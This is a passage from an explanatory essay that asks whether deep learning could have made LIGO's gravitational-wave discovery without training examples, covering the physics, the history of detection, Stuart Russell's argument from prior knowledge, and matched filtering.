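# Can deep learning make discoveries like LIGO's without training examples?

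## How LIGO detected gravitational waves, and what the question asks

On 14 September 2015, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) recorded a gravitational wave from two merging black holes at both of its detectors, in Washington State and Louisiana. Albert Einstein had predicted such waves in 1916, and experimenters had been trying to detect one since the 1960s, with no existing recording to work from. Rainer Weiss, Barry Barish and Kip Thorne won the 2017 Nobel Prize in Physics for the detection.

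Deep learning trains many-layered neural networks. A program repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce a measured error or raise a measured reward. Its most familiar form depends on training examples, which are instances of the task, usually an input paired with its correct output. For example, a network that finds tumours in scans has typically trained on thousands of scans in which doctors marked the tumours. Could a system that learns this way make a discovery like LIGO's, where nobody has yet recorded the thing to be found? Some AI researchers have argued that it could not, for that reason.

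The question is too broad to answer as posed, because "LIGO's discovery" covers a century of work by people with very different jobs. Each of them started with something, such as a theory, a failed instrument, a calculation, or a list of noise sources. This section covers the physics needed to understand the question, then the history, focusing mainly on what people had and lacked at each point.

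### Strain, and how to measure it with light

General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, treats gravity as curvature of space and time. When masses accelerate asymmetrically, as two orbiting bodies do, the change in curvature travels outward at the speed of light as a gravitational wave. As the wave passes, it stretches distances in one direction and shrinks them at right angles to it, and half a cycle later the two directions swap.

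Strain, written *h*, is the fractional change in length that the wave causes. For a detector with two equal arms at right angles, each of length *L*, the wave opens up a difference between the arms of

$$\Delta L = hL$$

The 2015 signal peaked at a strain of 1.0 × 10⁻²¹, as Abbott and colleagues (2016), in *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger*, reported in the paper that announced the discovery. LIGO's arms are 4 km long, so

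$$\Delta L = 10^{-21} \times 4\times10^{3}\ \text{m} = 4\times10^{-18}\ \text{m}$$

This is a few hundred times smaller than the diameter of a proton. (Some texts write *h* = 2Δ*L*/*L* instead, among them Pitkin, Reid and colleagues (2011), in *Gravitational Wave Detection by Interferometry (Ground and Space)*. Their Δ*L* is the change in one separation only. One arm grows by 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ m while the other shrinks by the same amount, so the two formulas agree.)

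An interferometer can measure a change that small by comparing the lengths of two light paths. A laser beam meets a half-transparent mirror, called the beam splitter, which sends half of the light down each arm. A mirror at the far end of each arm reflects the light back, and the two beams overlap again at the splitter. The combined light is brighter where the crests of the two waves line up, and it cancels where the crests of one meet the troughs of the other. If one arm grows relative to the other, the alignment of the waves shifts, which changes the brightness at the output, and a photodetector records the change.

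Light travels each arm twice, so the two paths differ by 8 × 10⁻¹⁸ m. LIGO's laser has a wavelength of 1,064 nanometres, so the two beams slip out of step by less than a hundred-billionth of a wavelength. An additional mirror in each arm keeps the light bouncing back and forth, which multiplies the slip by 300, to about two billionths of a wavelength. The principle is simple and old (Albert Michelson built such instruments in the nineteenth century). Nearly all of the difficulty lies in stopping everything else from moving the mirrors or disturbing the light by more than a gravitational wave does.

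### From the prediction to the recording

Einstein had his field equations and not much else when he predicted the waves in 1916. He considered gravity so weak that space is almost flat, and in that limit his equations turn into a wave equation, of the same mathematical family as the one for light. Two years later he published a formula for how strong the waves from a given source should be. In modern notation it reads

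$$h_{jk} = \frac{2G}{c^4 r}\,\ddot{I}_{jk}(t - r/c)$$

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *c* the speed of light, *r* the distance to the source, and *I* a quantity (the quadrupole moment) that describes how the source's mass spreads out in different directions. The two dots mean that what counts is how its rate of change itself changes. Einstein's version was off by a factor of two, which Arthur Eddington later put right. With *c*⁴ in the denominator the answer is always small, and Einstein understood as much.

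LIGO found two bodies of roughly 35 solar masses each, 350 km apart and 1.3 billion light-years away. For these values, the formula gives a strain of about 2 × 10⁻²¹, which is within a factor of about two of the recorded peak. That is surprisingly close, because the formula assumes slow bodies with weak gravity, and these two were moving at about half the speed of light.

For decades, though, physicists did not agree that the waves were real. According to *The Emergence of Gravitational Wave Science* (Holst, Sarbach and colleagues, 2016), it was unclear whether the waves were just an artefact of the coordinates, like a line on a map that matches nothing on the ground. It was also unclear whether the full equations, without the weak-gravity approximation, had well-behaved wave solutions, and whether a wave could transfer energy in a way that an instrument could detect. Einstein himself changed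 his mind. In the mid-1930s he and Nathan Rosen wrote a paper concluding that the full theory did not allow such waves. *Physical Review* sent it to a referee, Howard Percy Robertson, who found an error; Einstein took offence and withdrew the paper. Robertson then explained the problem to Einstein's new assistant, Leopold Infeld, and the version published elsewhere in January 1937 reached the opposite conclusion.

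The argument continued at a 1957 conference in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and theorists settled it only in the 1960s, when Hermann Bondi, Roger Penrose and others put the waves on firm mathematical ground. For more than forty years, experts had the equations but could not agree on what followed from them. This matters for judging how much having the theory helps as a starting point.

In the 1960s, Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland hung up large aluminium bars, isolated them from vibration, and watched for a passing gravitational wave to set them ringing. He chose bars that rang at about 1,600 hertz, near where theorists expected the waves from collapsing stars to be strongest. His detectors stood up to 1,000 km apart, and he reported that they rang together about once a day. *Detection of gravitational radiation*, written while the matter was still in dispute, gives two grounds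 for his claim: the bars rang together more often than chance would produce, and the timing followed the Earth's rotation relative to the stars, as it should for a source out in the Galaxy.

More than a dozen groups joined the search. Logan (1973), in *Gravitational waves*, a progress report for *Physics Today*, found that no one had reproduced Weber's results, and laboratories in the United States, Germany, Britain and Russia never did. Weber's bars could register strains of about 10⁻¹⁶, some 100,000 times larger than the wave LIGO eventually detected, and Pitkin and colleagues think it unlikely that he saw gravitational waves. He left behind an experimental field and the practice of comparing distant detectors. But his recordings were almost certainly noise, so anyone who used them as examples of gravitational waves would have learned the wrong pattern.

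The interferometer was the alternative to the bar. Physicists had suggested it by the early 1960s, though people sometimes credit Weiss with the idea. In *Electromagnetically Coupled Broadband Gravitational Antenna*, a progress report for a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Weiss (1972) added a design with a detailed analysis of the noise. According to the abstract of the report's 2022 republication, no earlier paper on the idea had offered this. David Shoemaker, in his editorial note to the republication, credits the report with starting a new field of science.

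In a noise analysis of this kind, physicists list everything that could imitate a wave, calculate the size of each effect, and compare it with the wave they hope to see. Pitkin and colleagues give figures for ground vibration. At a quiet site the ground shakes by about 10⁻⁷/*f*² metres per root hertz (the usual unit for noise spread over many frequencies), where *f* is the frequency in hertz. At 30 hertz that is about 10⁻¹⁰. If the mirror may move by no more than 3 × 10⁻²⁰ in the same unit, the detector has to reduce the shaking by a factor of more than a billion. Hanging the mirror from a pendulum helps because, well above the pendulum's natural frequency, the motion that gets through falls as 1/*f*². A pendulum that swings once a second lets through about 1/900 of a 30-hertz shake, and pendulums hung one below another multiply their reductions. Physicists can do similar calculations for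 the jiggling of molecules in the mirrors and for the graininess of light. They can do all of this without having seen a gravitational wave, but they need an estimate of how strong the waves will be, which came from theory.

Meanwhile, astronomers found indirect evidence that the waves exist. A pulsar is a collapsed star whose radio pulses arrive at very regular intervals. Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered one in orbit around another star and used the timing of its pulses to work out the size and period of the orbit. Taylor and Joel Weisberg later found that the system was losing energy at a rate consistent with gravitational waves carrying it away. Hulse and Taylor won the 1993 Nobel Prize. The evidence of energy loss removed most of the detector builders' worry that the waves might not exist, but nobody had yet directly measured the stretching that the waves cause.

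Theorists also had to work out what a recording would look like. This took a long time because the equations for two black holes have no neat formula as a solution. Karl Schwarzschild had found the solution for a single black hole in 1916, and Roy Kerr the one for a rotating black hole in 1963. From the 1970s, theorists calculated how a disturbed black hole rings as it settles down. In the 1990s, they refined the description of the earlier stage, in which the two bodies spiral towards each other, by adding successive corrections to Newton's laws. Researchers in numerical relativity (the solution of Einstein's equations by computer) learned to simulate the stage in between, the merger, reliably only about ten years before the detection. By 2015 the collaboration had accurate predicted waveforms to use as templates, which are signal shapes calculated in advance and compared with the data. In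 machine learning terms, these were simulated examples, computed from a theory instead of recorded in the world.

In 1984, Weiss, Thorne and Ronald Drever founded the project that became LIGO, according to the magazine *Nautilus*, but the first large interferometers, in the United States, Italy, Germany and Japan, were not ready until the early 2000s. They observed together in various combinations from 2002 to 2011 and detected no waves, which set limits on how strong and how common the waves could be. In his Nobel lecture, *Ligo and the Discovery of Gravitational Waves, I*, Weiss (2017) thanked the United States National Science Foundation for taking a risk on a field with "an uncertain knowledge of sources". The theory specified the shape of a black-hole signal fairly exactly, but gave much less guidance on how often such a signal would appear, or whether it would appear at all.

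The upgrade, Advanced LIGO, began observing in 2015. Each of its mirrors is a 40-kilogram block of fused silica, the lowest of four linked pendulums hanging from a platform that actively cancels vibration. The pendulums and platform together reduce ground motion above 10 hertz by a factor of more than ten billion. The light travels through tubes 1.2 metres wide, at a pressure below a millionth of a pascal. In its best frequency band, the new detector was three to five times as sensitive as the old one. A detector that can sense a source three times as far away covers 27 times the volume of space. Pitkin and colleagues had written in 2011 that a detection might come within five years.

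At 09:50:45 UTC on 14 September 2015, a signal passed through LIGO's detector in Louisiana and reached the one in Washington State about 7 milliseconds later. Within 0.2 seconds it went through about eight cycles, while its frequency rose from 35 to 150 hertz and its strength grew to a peak. It then died away. The signal was unusually strong. The LIGO Scientific and Virgo Collaborations (2016) note in *The basic physics of the binary black hole merger GW150914* that it is visible in the filtered data without any template.

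Seeing a wiggle is still a long way from knowing that two black holes made it. The step from one to the other runs through a formula for the "chirp mass", a combination of the two masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ that governs how fast the pitch rises:

$$\dot f = \frac{96}{5}\,\pi^{8/3}\left(\frac{G\mathcal{M}}{c^3}\right)^{5/3} f^{11/3}, \qquad \text{where}\quad \mathcal{M}^5 = \frac{m_1^3\, m_2^3}{m_1+m_2}$$

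Here *f* is the frequency of the wave at some moment and *ḟ* is the rate at which it is rising. One can estimate both from the recording, so the chirp mass ℳ is the only unknown. Abbott and colleagues got about 30 solar masses, which implies a total mass of at least about 70. At the peak the two objects were circling each other 75 times a second, half the frequency of the wave. Bodies of that mass can only orbit so fast if they are about 350 km apart. Ordinary stars would not fit in that space, and neutron stars would fit but are too light. For a neutron star and a black hole to have the right chirp mass, the black hole would have to be so heavy that the pair would have merged at a much lower frequency. The only remaining possibility is two black holes. This reasoning uses no earlier recording of a merger, though nearly every step relies on general relativity.

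The full analysis found that two black holes, of 36 and 29 solar masses, had merged into one of 62 and radiated the remaining three solar masses as gravitational waves. This kind of signal was expected, but the source was somewhat surprising. Nobody had observed a pair of black holes before, and according to Holst and colleagues, both were heavier than astrophysicists had thought binary star evolution could produce.

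LIGO works with the Virgo detector in Italy and KAGRA in Japan. LIGO's *GWTC-5.0* (2026), the 26 May news release for the latest catalogue, lists 390 events up to January 2025, of which 161 were new. The release calls the events confirmed, but the more technical summary, LIGO (2026), calls them candidates. An event needs only a probability of at least 50% of being astrophysical to be included, so a few of the 390 are probably noise. For 104 of the new events, noise would imitate the signal that well less than once a year. In December, the collaboration plans to release data from the last part of the observing run. For deep learning, 390 events is a very small collection, and LIGO had none before its first detection in September 2015.

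### Four ways for a machine to learn or search

Whether a machine could have done any of this depends on its method, because methods differ in what they need to start from. Four methods come up repeatedly below.

When most people talk about training examples, they mean the kind used in supervised learning. The network receives an input, such as a second of detector data, and produces an output, such as "signal" or "no signal". The program compares this with the correct answer, expresses the error as a number, works out how each of the network's internal numbers contributed to it, and adjusts them all slightly to reduce the error. After many thousands of rounds, the network should do well on inputs it has not seen before. Supervised learning needs correct answers, but these don't have to come from recorded signals, since one can compute a waveform and add it to noise. LIGO added networks of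 this kind to cross-check the results in its 2026 catalogue. They were trained on large libraries of simulated signals and can estimate a source's properties quickly. A further step corrects their estimates towards those of a more rigorous calculation.

Self-supervised training does without separately supplied answers, because the data contain them. Language models learn this way. The program takes a passage of text, hides what comes next, and has the model assign a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The measured error is

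$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

which is small when the model gave a high probability to the piece of text *x*ₜ that did come next. Nobody has to label anything, so the training text can run to a sizeable part of everything people have written. To predict a physics textbook well, it helps to pick up some of the physics. A language model trained only on text from before September 2015 would have met general relativity, Weiss's noise analysis and the quarrel over Weber's bars, and no description of a recorded wave. It would have started with a great deal of prior knowledge, meaning whatever a person or system has before starting on the problem, and so did the physicists.

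In reinforcement learning, the system is never shown the correct action. It acts and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went. A program that learns a board game this way plays many games against itself, and after each one, training makes the winning side's moves slightly more likely. Developers now also train language models this way on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. The system needs no examples of good play, but it does need somewhere to practise, many attempts, and a reward that measures the intended goal. For a detector, a natural reward would be low noise, which an engineer can measure when no wave is arriving.

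The last method, search with a simulator, may involve no learning. A simulator is a program that calculates how a proposed instrument would behave. The search proposes a design, the simulator calculates its performance, and an objective function turns that performance into a single number to maximize or minimize. The search then changes the design, keeps the changes that improve the number, and repeats. Gravitational-wave physicists had such simulators well before anyone thought of using them with a search algorithm. *Interferometer Techniques for Gravitational-Wave Detection* (Bond, Brown and colleagues, 2015) describes one called Finesse, and explains that people in the field rarely work out an interferometer's behaviour from first principles, because exact solutions get complicated with only a few components. The physics of each component is simple and well understood, which is why physicists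 can trust the simulation. Such a search can find designs that no one has thought of, but it can't discover physics that the simulator leaves out.

### The stages

The steps from 1916 to 2015 fall into four kinds of work, which the later sections examine in this order:

1. **Recognising the signal.** Telling a passing wave from noise, when theory can say what it should look like but nobody has recorded one.
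2. **Designing and controlling the detector.** Choosing its layout, which means the optical components and how they connect, and then holding the mirrors still enough for it to work.
3. **Finding the theory.** Arriving at the laws that predict the waves and give their shape and strength, as Einstein did and as later theorists did for merging black holes.
4. **Carrying out the open-ended research.** Work in which the question, the method and the test of success must themselves be found: deciding that the waves were worth decades of effort, giving up on bars in favour of interferometers, and concluding that Weber's coincidences were not what he took them for.

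## The argument from missing training examples

The LIGO example comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the most widely used AI textbook. In *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019), a book for general readers, he uses the detection to show what he thinks deep learning leaves out. He argues there from prior knowledge and doesn't mention a shortage of training examples. His argument is better than the one from missing examples.

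### What Russell wrote

Russell describes the wave's arrival and then what people had to learn to detect it, from Thales rubbing amber with wool, through Newton's laws, to lasers and computers. In principle, he writes, one could treat this whole history as a single calculation that takes in everything humans have ever perceived and outputs a hypothesis about what the LIGO scientists saw on their screens in September 2015. He calls this the purely data-driven view of learning. It would be the crowning success of deep learning with big data and big networks, "but it cannot be done". The only plausible explanation he sees for the detection is that the scientists combined their recordings with physics they already knew. Earlier scientists had learned that physics by using what they already knew, and so on back through history.

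In this account, people use prior knowledge in two ways. The first is to decide, before any learning begins, what counts as data. They give a model that predicts how much a gravitational wave stretches space the masses of the black holes, but not the day of the week or the baseball schedule. For a model of traffic on the San Francisco Bay Bridge, they include the day and the schedule and leave out the black holes.

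The other job is to supply concepts. Newton could work with mass and acceleration because Galileo and others had developed them. Russell thinks that programs can invent concepts in simple cases. For example, a robot watching people play backgammon might notice that they sometimes move three or four pieces instead of one or two. If it can define a new term, "doubles", for two dice that show the same number, it can state the rules much more briefly. But for a complicated theory, the number of possible new concepts is enormous, and in 2019 nobody knew how to search through them. Russell wrote that deep learning systems were mostly data-driven and that their designers could build in only "very weak forms of prior knowledge".

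### From missing knowledge to missing examples

The version about training examples combines the LIGO story with a complaint that Russell and others have made separately. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast conversation *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), Russell pointed out that a child can learn what a giraffe is from one drawing in a picture book, while deep learning systems needed thousands or millions of pictures. Some researchers seemed to think that billions or trillions of examples would be enough for harder tasks, but Russell replied that the universe does not contain enough data for that. Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, made the point about discovery. He said that curing cancer this way would require training the system on 60 million other diseases and their cures, and there are no such examples.

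If we put gravitational waves in place of cancer, the argument goes like this:

1. Deep learning can learn a task only from many examples of that task.
2. Before September 2015, there were no examples of detecting a gravitational wave.
3. Therefore deep learning could not have detected one.

The argument depends on using the word "example" in two ways. If an example has to be a recording of a real wave, the premise about LIGO is true, but the premise about deep learning is false, because a network can also learn from calculated signals. Physicists had plenty of calculated signals by 2015, so counting them as examples makes the premise about LIGO false.

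The premise about deep learning is also too broad. It fits supervised learning fairly well, but not the self-supervised training of language models or a search with a simulator, neither of which needs labelled examples of the task. In May 2020, a few weeks before the conversation between Russell and Pinker came out, OpenAI published results for its language model GPT-3, which could often do a new task after seeing a handful of examples in its prompt, with no further training.

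Even plentiful examples don't guarantee that a network learns the right thing. In an interview for Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, Russell describes image-recognition networks that scored about 98% on a standard test, where people who had practised for weeks got about 95%. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then found that, in many cases, the networks did just as well with the object removed and only a few pixels around the border left. The networks had picked up on backgrounds that tended to go with certain objects.

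The biggest problem with the argument is that it would also rule out the physicists, who succeeded without recorded examples. If a lack of examples stops deep learning but did not stop them, they must have had something else they could use instead. Russell's answer is that they could use prior knowledge. So the argument from missing examples works only if his argument about knowledge does.

### Four meanings of "without training examples"

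People who say a machine must make a discovery "without training examples" may have any of four conditions in mind. LIGO's physicists met only some of them.

| What the learner must do without | Did LIGO's physicists do without it? |
|---|---|
| Recorded instances | Yes, until September 2015 |
| Simulated instances as well | Not in the 2015 search, which used calculated waveforms. Weiss had none for merging black holes when he analysed the noise in 1972 |
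| A description of the solution in anything it has read | It depends on the job. Weiss had no earlier noise analysis of the design to copy, while the builders of Advanced LIGO had decades of papers |
| All relevant prior knowledge | No, at any stage |

A fair test can withhold recorded gravitational waves from a machine, because nobody had any before LIGO's detection. It can also withhold descriptions of the solution. A language model built today was probably trained on thousands of pages about LIGO, so any detector it "designs" may be reproduced from them. The cut-off date for the training data should depend on the task. A machine that attempts Weiss's work should have the physics of 1972 and none of the later papers, while one that searches the 2015 data should be allowed the calculated waveforms, because the people who searched that data had them.

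Taking away all prior knowledge would instead test whether a machine can get from raw observation to modern physics by itself. Russell's data-driven picture is about this question. But humanity took many centuries to get there, and no individual has ever done it alone, so a machine that failed this test would have failed at something no LIGO physicist attempted.

A machine given all the physics of 1972 could read far more of it than Weiss could. That seems an unfair advantage if the aim is to compare how efficiently people and machines learn. But if the question is whether the machine can make the discovery at all, the amount it reads matters much less than whether the material contained the answer.

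### Why every learner needs assumptions

Even the strictest condition in the table must allow the learner some assumptions, because a learner with none could not learn anything. David Hume gave the classic argument in the eighteenth century. Whenever we infer something unobserved from what we have observed, we assume that nature will carry on in the same way. We can't prove this by logic, since nature could change tomorrow without contradiction. We can't prove it from experience either, because arguing that nature will be regular in future because it has been so far already relies on the assumption.

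In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that even if nature is regular, we still have to decide which regularities to expect. Suppose someone had claimed that gravity obeys Einstein's equations until 14 September 2015 and different equations from then on. Physicists would rightly have dismissed this theory, but they couldn't have based that decision on their measurements, because every observation before that date fitted both theories equally well.

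A small example makes this exact. Imagine an alarm that must answer "wave" or "noise" from three yes-or-no facts: whether the Louisiana detector responded, whether the Washington detector responded, and whether the ground was still. There are 2³ = 8 possible situations. A rule gives an answer for each of them, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A teacher who knows the correct rule gives the learner the answers for six situations, leaving out the two in which a single detector responds while the ground is still. Four rules fit everything the teacher has said:

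| | Only Louisiana responds, ground still | Only Washington responds, ground still |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | wave | wave |
| Rule B | wave | noise |
| Rule C | noise | wave |
| Rule D | noise | noise |

Whatever the learner guesses for the two missing situations, one of the four rules makes both guesses right, two make one of them right, and one makes both wrong. The average is one right out of two, so the learner might as well toss a coin. More generally, if there are *n* situations the learner has not seen, and *k* is the number it gets right, its average score over all the rules that fit is

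$$\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{k=0}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\frac{k}{n}=\frac{1}{2}$$

In 1996 David Wolpert proved that, averaged over all possible rules, every learning method does equally well on cases it has not seen. This result, one of the "no free lunch" theorems, applies to a neural network, a physicist, or a program that always answers "wave".

A physicist would readily choose rule D. A gravitational wave passes straight through the Earth, so it should show up in both detectors if both are sensitive enough. The teacher's six answers don't contain that fact. One could also choose D because it is the simplest rule, "wave" only when both detectors respond and the ground is still, but a preference for simple rules is an assumption too.

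The same example shows why prior knowledge reduces the number of examples needed. A learner with no other information needs log₂ 256 = 8 yes-or-no answers to pick one rule out of 256, and each labelled situation supplies one answer. Someone who already knows that the correct rule is either C or D needs only one. Russell makes much the same point about the giraffe when he says that nobody can learn reliably from a single example without a great deal of prior knowledge. The LIGO scientists also learned from a single example. General relativity describes a pair of black holes merging from a roughly circular orbit using about fifteen numbers, including their masses, spins and distance from us. A 0.2-second recording was enough to estimate the most important ones. Without the theory, the scientists could have fitted any number of other explanations to the recording.

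However, none of this counts against deep learning in particular. Wolpert's average gives equal weight to every possible rule, including the vast majority that have no pattern, but the real world does have patterns. Neural networks also have built-in assumptions. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small pattern-detectors at every position in its input, which builds in the assumption that a cat in the corner of a picture is still a cat, or that a signal has the same shape whenever it arrives. Such assumptions provide far less information than general relativity, but they help a lot.

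A learner can also get its assumptions from earlier learning. Russell borrows Goodman's term "overhypothesis" for knowledge that narrows down which hypotheses are worth considering. In Goodman's example, someone opens several bags of marbles and finds that each contains only one colour. She then takes a single blue marble from a new bag and expects the rest to be blue, because of what she learned from the other bags. In the 2020 conversation, Russell accepted that training a deep network on one thing might, to some extent, give it useful assumptions about another. He thought there was "probably some truth" in the idea that a network that has been learning for years could build up internal features that make the next concept easier to learn.

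### Can a network get prior knowledge by reading?

For a machine, the obvious source of the physicists' knowledge is what physicists have written. Russell saw this in 2019, writing a few pages before the LIGO example in *Human Compatible* that a machine that really understood language could skip tens of thousands of years of learning. Even individual words carry the results of past research. "Copper" refers to a substance with a density, a melting point and many other properties to discover. He contrasts it with "arglebarglium", his own word for an equally large collection of atoms chosen at random, about which there is nothing useful to learn. He adds that later scientists had only the books and papers of earlier ones, never their sensory experiences. If so, much of the knowledge that made LIGO possible was passed on as text, which is what language models train on.

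At the time, Russell did not think machines could learn well from reading. Reading takes knowledge, and most knowledge comes from reading, so a program that starts with little of either tends to misread things, store its mistakes, and then misread more. His example was NELL, a program at Carnegie Mellon University that collected over 120 million "beliefs" from the web between 2010 and 2018. It assigned high confidence to only 3% of them, and people had to keep deleting nonsense, such as the belief that Nepal is also known as the United States. In 2020 Russell said that deep learning systems could not read a book and then use what they had learned to design a radio telescope. The same year, he said on the podcast Practical AI that you can't just put theorems and proofs into a deep learning system and expect it to learn mathematics, and that you would need symbolic logic for that.

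Some of this is now out of date. Russell mentions Aristo as an attempt to pass school science tests. A month before his book came out, Aristo correctly answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on an eighth-grade exam, mostly thanks to language models. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language. Developers had also trained such models by reinforcement learning, so reading proofs may not have been enough alone. NELL added its own conclusions to its store and built on them, whether or not they were right. Language models probably avoided this problem because training compares each of their predictions with what a person actually wrote next.

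Language models do need an extraordinary amount of text, which Russell put at 20 or 30 trillion words in an interview with CNN (2023). Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for fifty years would read about 2.2 billion words, so the training text amounts to roughly 10,000 such lifetimes of reading. His complaint about the giraffe therefore still partly holds, at least for the training as a whole.

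A more serious reply is that absorbing knowledge is different from building on it. In *If We Succeed*, an essay in *Daedalus*, Russell (2022) called the language models of the time brittle and "often parrot-like", and listed the cumulative use of knowledge among the breakthroughs that AI still needed. LIGO's chirp mass illustrates the difference. A language model has read about it many times and can explain it or put numbers into the formula. But a physicist first had to notice that the early part of the signal depends on the two masses mainly through one combination of them, and see that the combination deserved a name, so that others could use it to work out new things. Russell has this kind of step in mind, and a model's good explanation of the chirp mass is no evidence that it could take one.

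A model may not retain a new idea, because its internal numbers usually stay fixed after training. According to TechDefused, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, counts learning over time and durable memory among the things that current models lack. Developers work around this by having a model save notes and read them later. Scientific knowledge accumulates in much the same way, as Russell's remark about books and papers implies. So the lack of built-in memory doesn't seem decisive, and it matters less than whether the notes contain ideas worth building on.

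Looking inside a model doesn't settle the matter either. When CNN asked Russell whether anyone knows how large language models work, he answered, "To a first approximation? No." The alternative is to test a model on problems whose solutions it can't have read, for instance by training it only on text from before a discovery. Russell suggested a task of this kind in 2019: read everything available up to the end of 1973, then assess how the impeachment process against President Nixon was likely to end. He thought the task was well beyond the technology of 2019.

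### Can a network make its own examples?

Reinforcement learning is another way to train a model when examples are missing. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for instance, learned chess entirely from games against itself. *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping* (2025) combined reinforcement learning with physics simulations to train a controller for LIGO.

In both cases, people supplied a good deal of knowledge in a form other than training examples. AlphaZero had the rules of chess, and the LIGO team had a simulator that contained the relevant physics. As Russell says in Mindscape's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans* (2020), Go has known rules and a precise definition of winning, while even driving to the airport has neither.

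Time is another obstacle. If the reward had been for detecting a gravitational wave, it would have arrived once, 43 years after Weiss's report. Russell points out that AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, looked perhaps 50 moves ahead. Fifty commands to human muscles cover about a tenth of a second, whereas doing a PhD takes something like a trillion. People manage by planning in large units, such as "take a course" or "build a prototype", and filling in the details as they go. They inherit most of these units from their culture, and in 2020 Russell considered it a major unsolved problem how a machine could invent them itself. Language models have read about the units people already use, so they wouldn't have to discover the idea of a prototype by trial and error, though this doesn't show that they can carry out a plan that lasts for decades.

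### Russell's forecast

In the 2022 essay, Russell predicted that within the decade AI would swing away from end-to-end deep learning, in which one network does everything from the raw input to the final output. He expected systems made of separate parts with clear meanings, built on logic and probability theory, with deep learning connecting them to raw data. He acknowledged that many researchers disagreed. Two of his six reasons concerned prior knowledge. It lets a system learn from few examples, and telling a system something is often much easier than training it. His other reasons included the fragility of deep networks and their difficulty in expressing general knowledge.

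One of Russell's examples is close to LIGO's problem. The organisation that monitors the ban on nuclear tests has to pick out rare explosions from a great many vibrations. Its new monitoring system began as a probabilistic program, a description of how the data might have come about, with probabilities for the uncertain parts. A general-purpose algorithm then works backwards from the recordings to the events that best explain them. Russell says the first version took only a few minutes to write because its developers could state what they knew directly.

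More than four years later, the swing has not happened. The leading general-purpose systems are still large neural networks, trained mainly on text and then by reinforcement learning. They now run code and use proof checkers, which are the kind of logical tools Russell favours. But the network controls when they are used, whereas he expected logic and probability to form the core of the system. His forecast runs until about 2032.

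Other researchers also expect that something new is needed, though not necessarily what Russell predicted. In 2020, Russell reported that Hassabis thought deep learning would stall and researchers would have to bring back symbolic methods. More recently, TechDefused reported Hassabis as saying that one or two breakthroughs are still missing, but that large pre-trained models will probably remain at the core of any future general AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected an age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

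Russell still emphasises prior knowledge. In an article from the run-up to India's AI Impact Summit of February 2026, reposted by Infinity Compliance as *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*, he praises AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. He credits it with building physics and chemistry into the learning process instead of relying only on language models. AlphaFold is a deep network that had examples as well as prior knowledge, as it trained on well over 100,000 known protein structures. It supports his view that prior knowledge is worth building in, but it also suggests that a deep network can use more of this knowledge than he allowed in 2019.

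## Recognising a signal that no instrument has recorded

Physicists can use general relativity to calculate what a gravitational wave should look like before anyone has recorded one. They then have to measure how strongly that shape is present in a noisy recording. The standard method is the matched filter, which engineers developed for radar in the 1940s. It involves no learning, and neural networks have to perform at least as well.

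### How a matched filter works

Suppose a recording has 400 samples, each with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. A signal, if present, adds 0.25 to some samples and subtracts 0.25 from the others, in a pattern we know in advance. Nobody would spot it on a graph, because the noise is typically four times larger.

We now flip the sign of every sample where the pattern is negative and add up all 400. The signal contributes 0.25 each time, or 100 in total. The noise is as likely to be positive as negative, so it mostly cancels, and its sum has a standard deviation of √400 = 20. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore 100/20 = 5. Noise alone reaches a ratio of 5 about once in 3.5 million tries.

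Someone who doesn't know the pattern can still search by adding up the power, meaning the squares of the samples. The squares of the noise add up to about 400, with a spread of √(2 × 400) ≈ 28. The signal adds 400 × 0.25² = 25, which is only 0.9 standard deviations, and noise alone exceeds that about one time in five. To reach 5 standard deviations, the signal would have to be about 2.4 times as strong. Gravitational waves weaken in proportion to distance, so the source would have to be 2.4 times closer, and the search would cover about a thirteenth of the volume of space covered by a search that uses the known pattern.

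LIGO's noise is much stronger at some frequencies than at others, and the full formula takes this into account. Gebhard, Kilbertus and colleagues (2019), in *Convolutional neural networks*, write it as

$$\mathrm{SNR}(t_0)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{\tilde s(f)\,\tilde T^{*}(f)\,e^{2\pi i f t_0}}{S_n(f)}\,df$$

where *s* is the recording, *T* is the template and *t*₀ is the arrival time to test. The tildes mean that the program has split both into their frequencies *f*. It then does the following:

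1. At each frequency, multiply the recording by the template. (The star stands for the complex conjugate, which makes oscillations that are in step add up.)
2. Divide by *S*ₙ(*f*), the power of the noise at that frequency, so that very noisy frequencies count for little.
3. Add up the results over all frequencies, on a scale where noise alone typically gives about 1.
4. Repeat this for every arrival time and every template, and keep the peaks.

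If the noise is Gaussian and its statistical properties stay the same over time, no test finds more signals of a known shape than matched filtering does for the same number of false alarms. LIGO's noise doesn't meet either condition. It contains glitches, which are short bursts from causes such as scattered light, and Gebhard and colleagues report that there can be several a minute. The cause of one common type, the "blip", is poorly understood, and blips look much like the signal from a merger of two very heavy black holes.

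The number of templates also matters. The 2015 search used about 250,000. If these had been independent, noise would have pushed at least one to a ratio of 5 about once in every 14 moments tested. They overlap a great deal, so the true rate is lower, but a ratio of 5 in one detector is still clearly not a discovery.

### How LIGO found the 2015 signal

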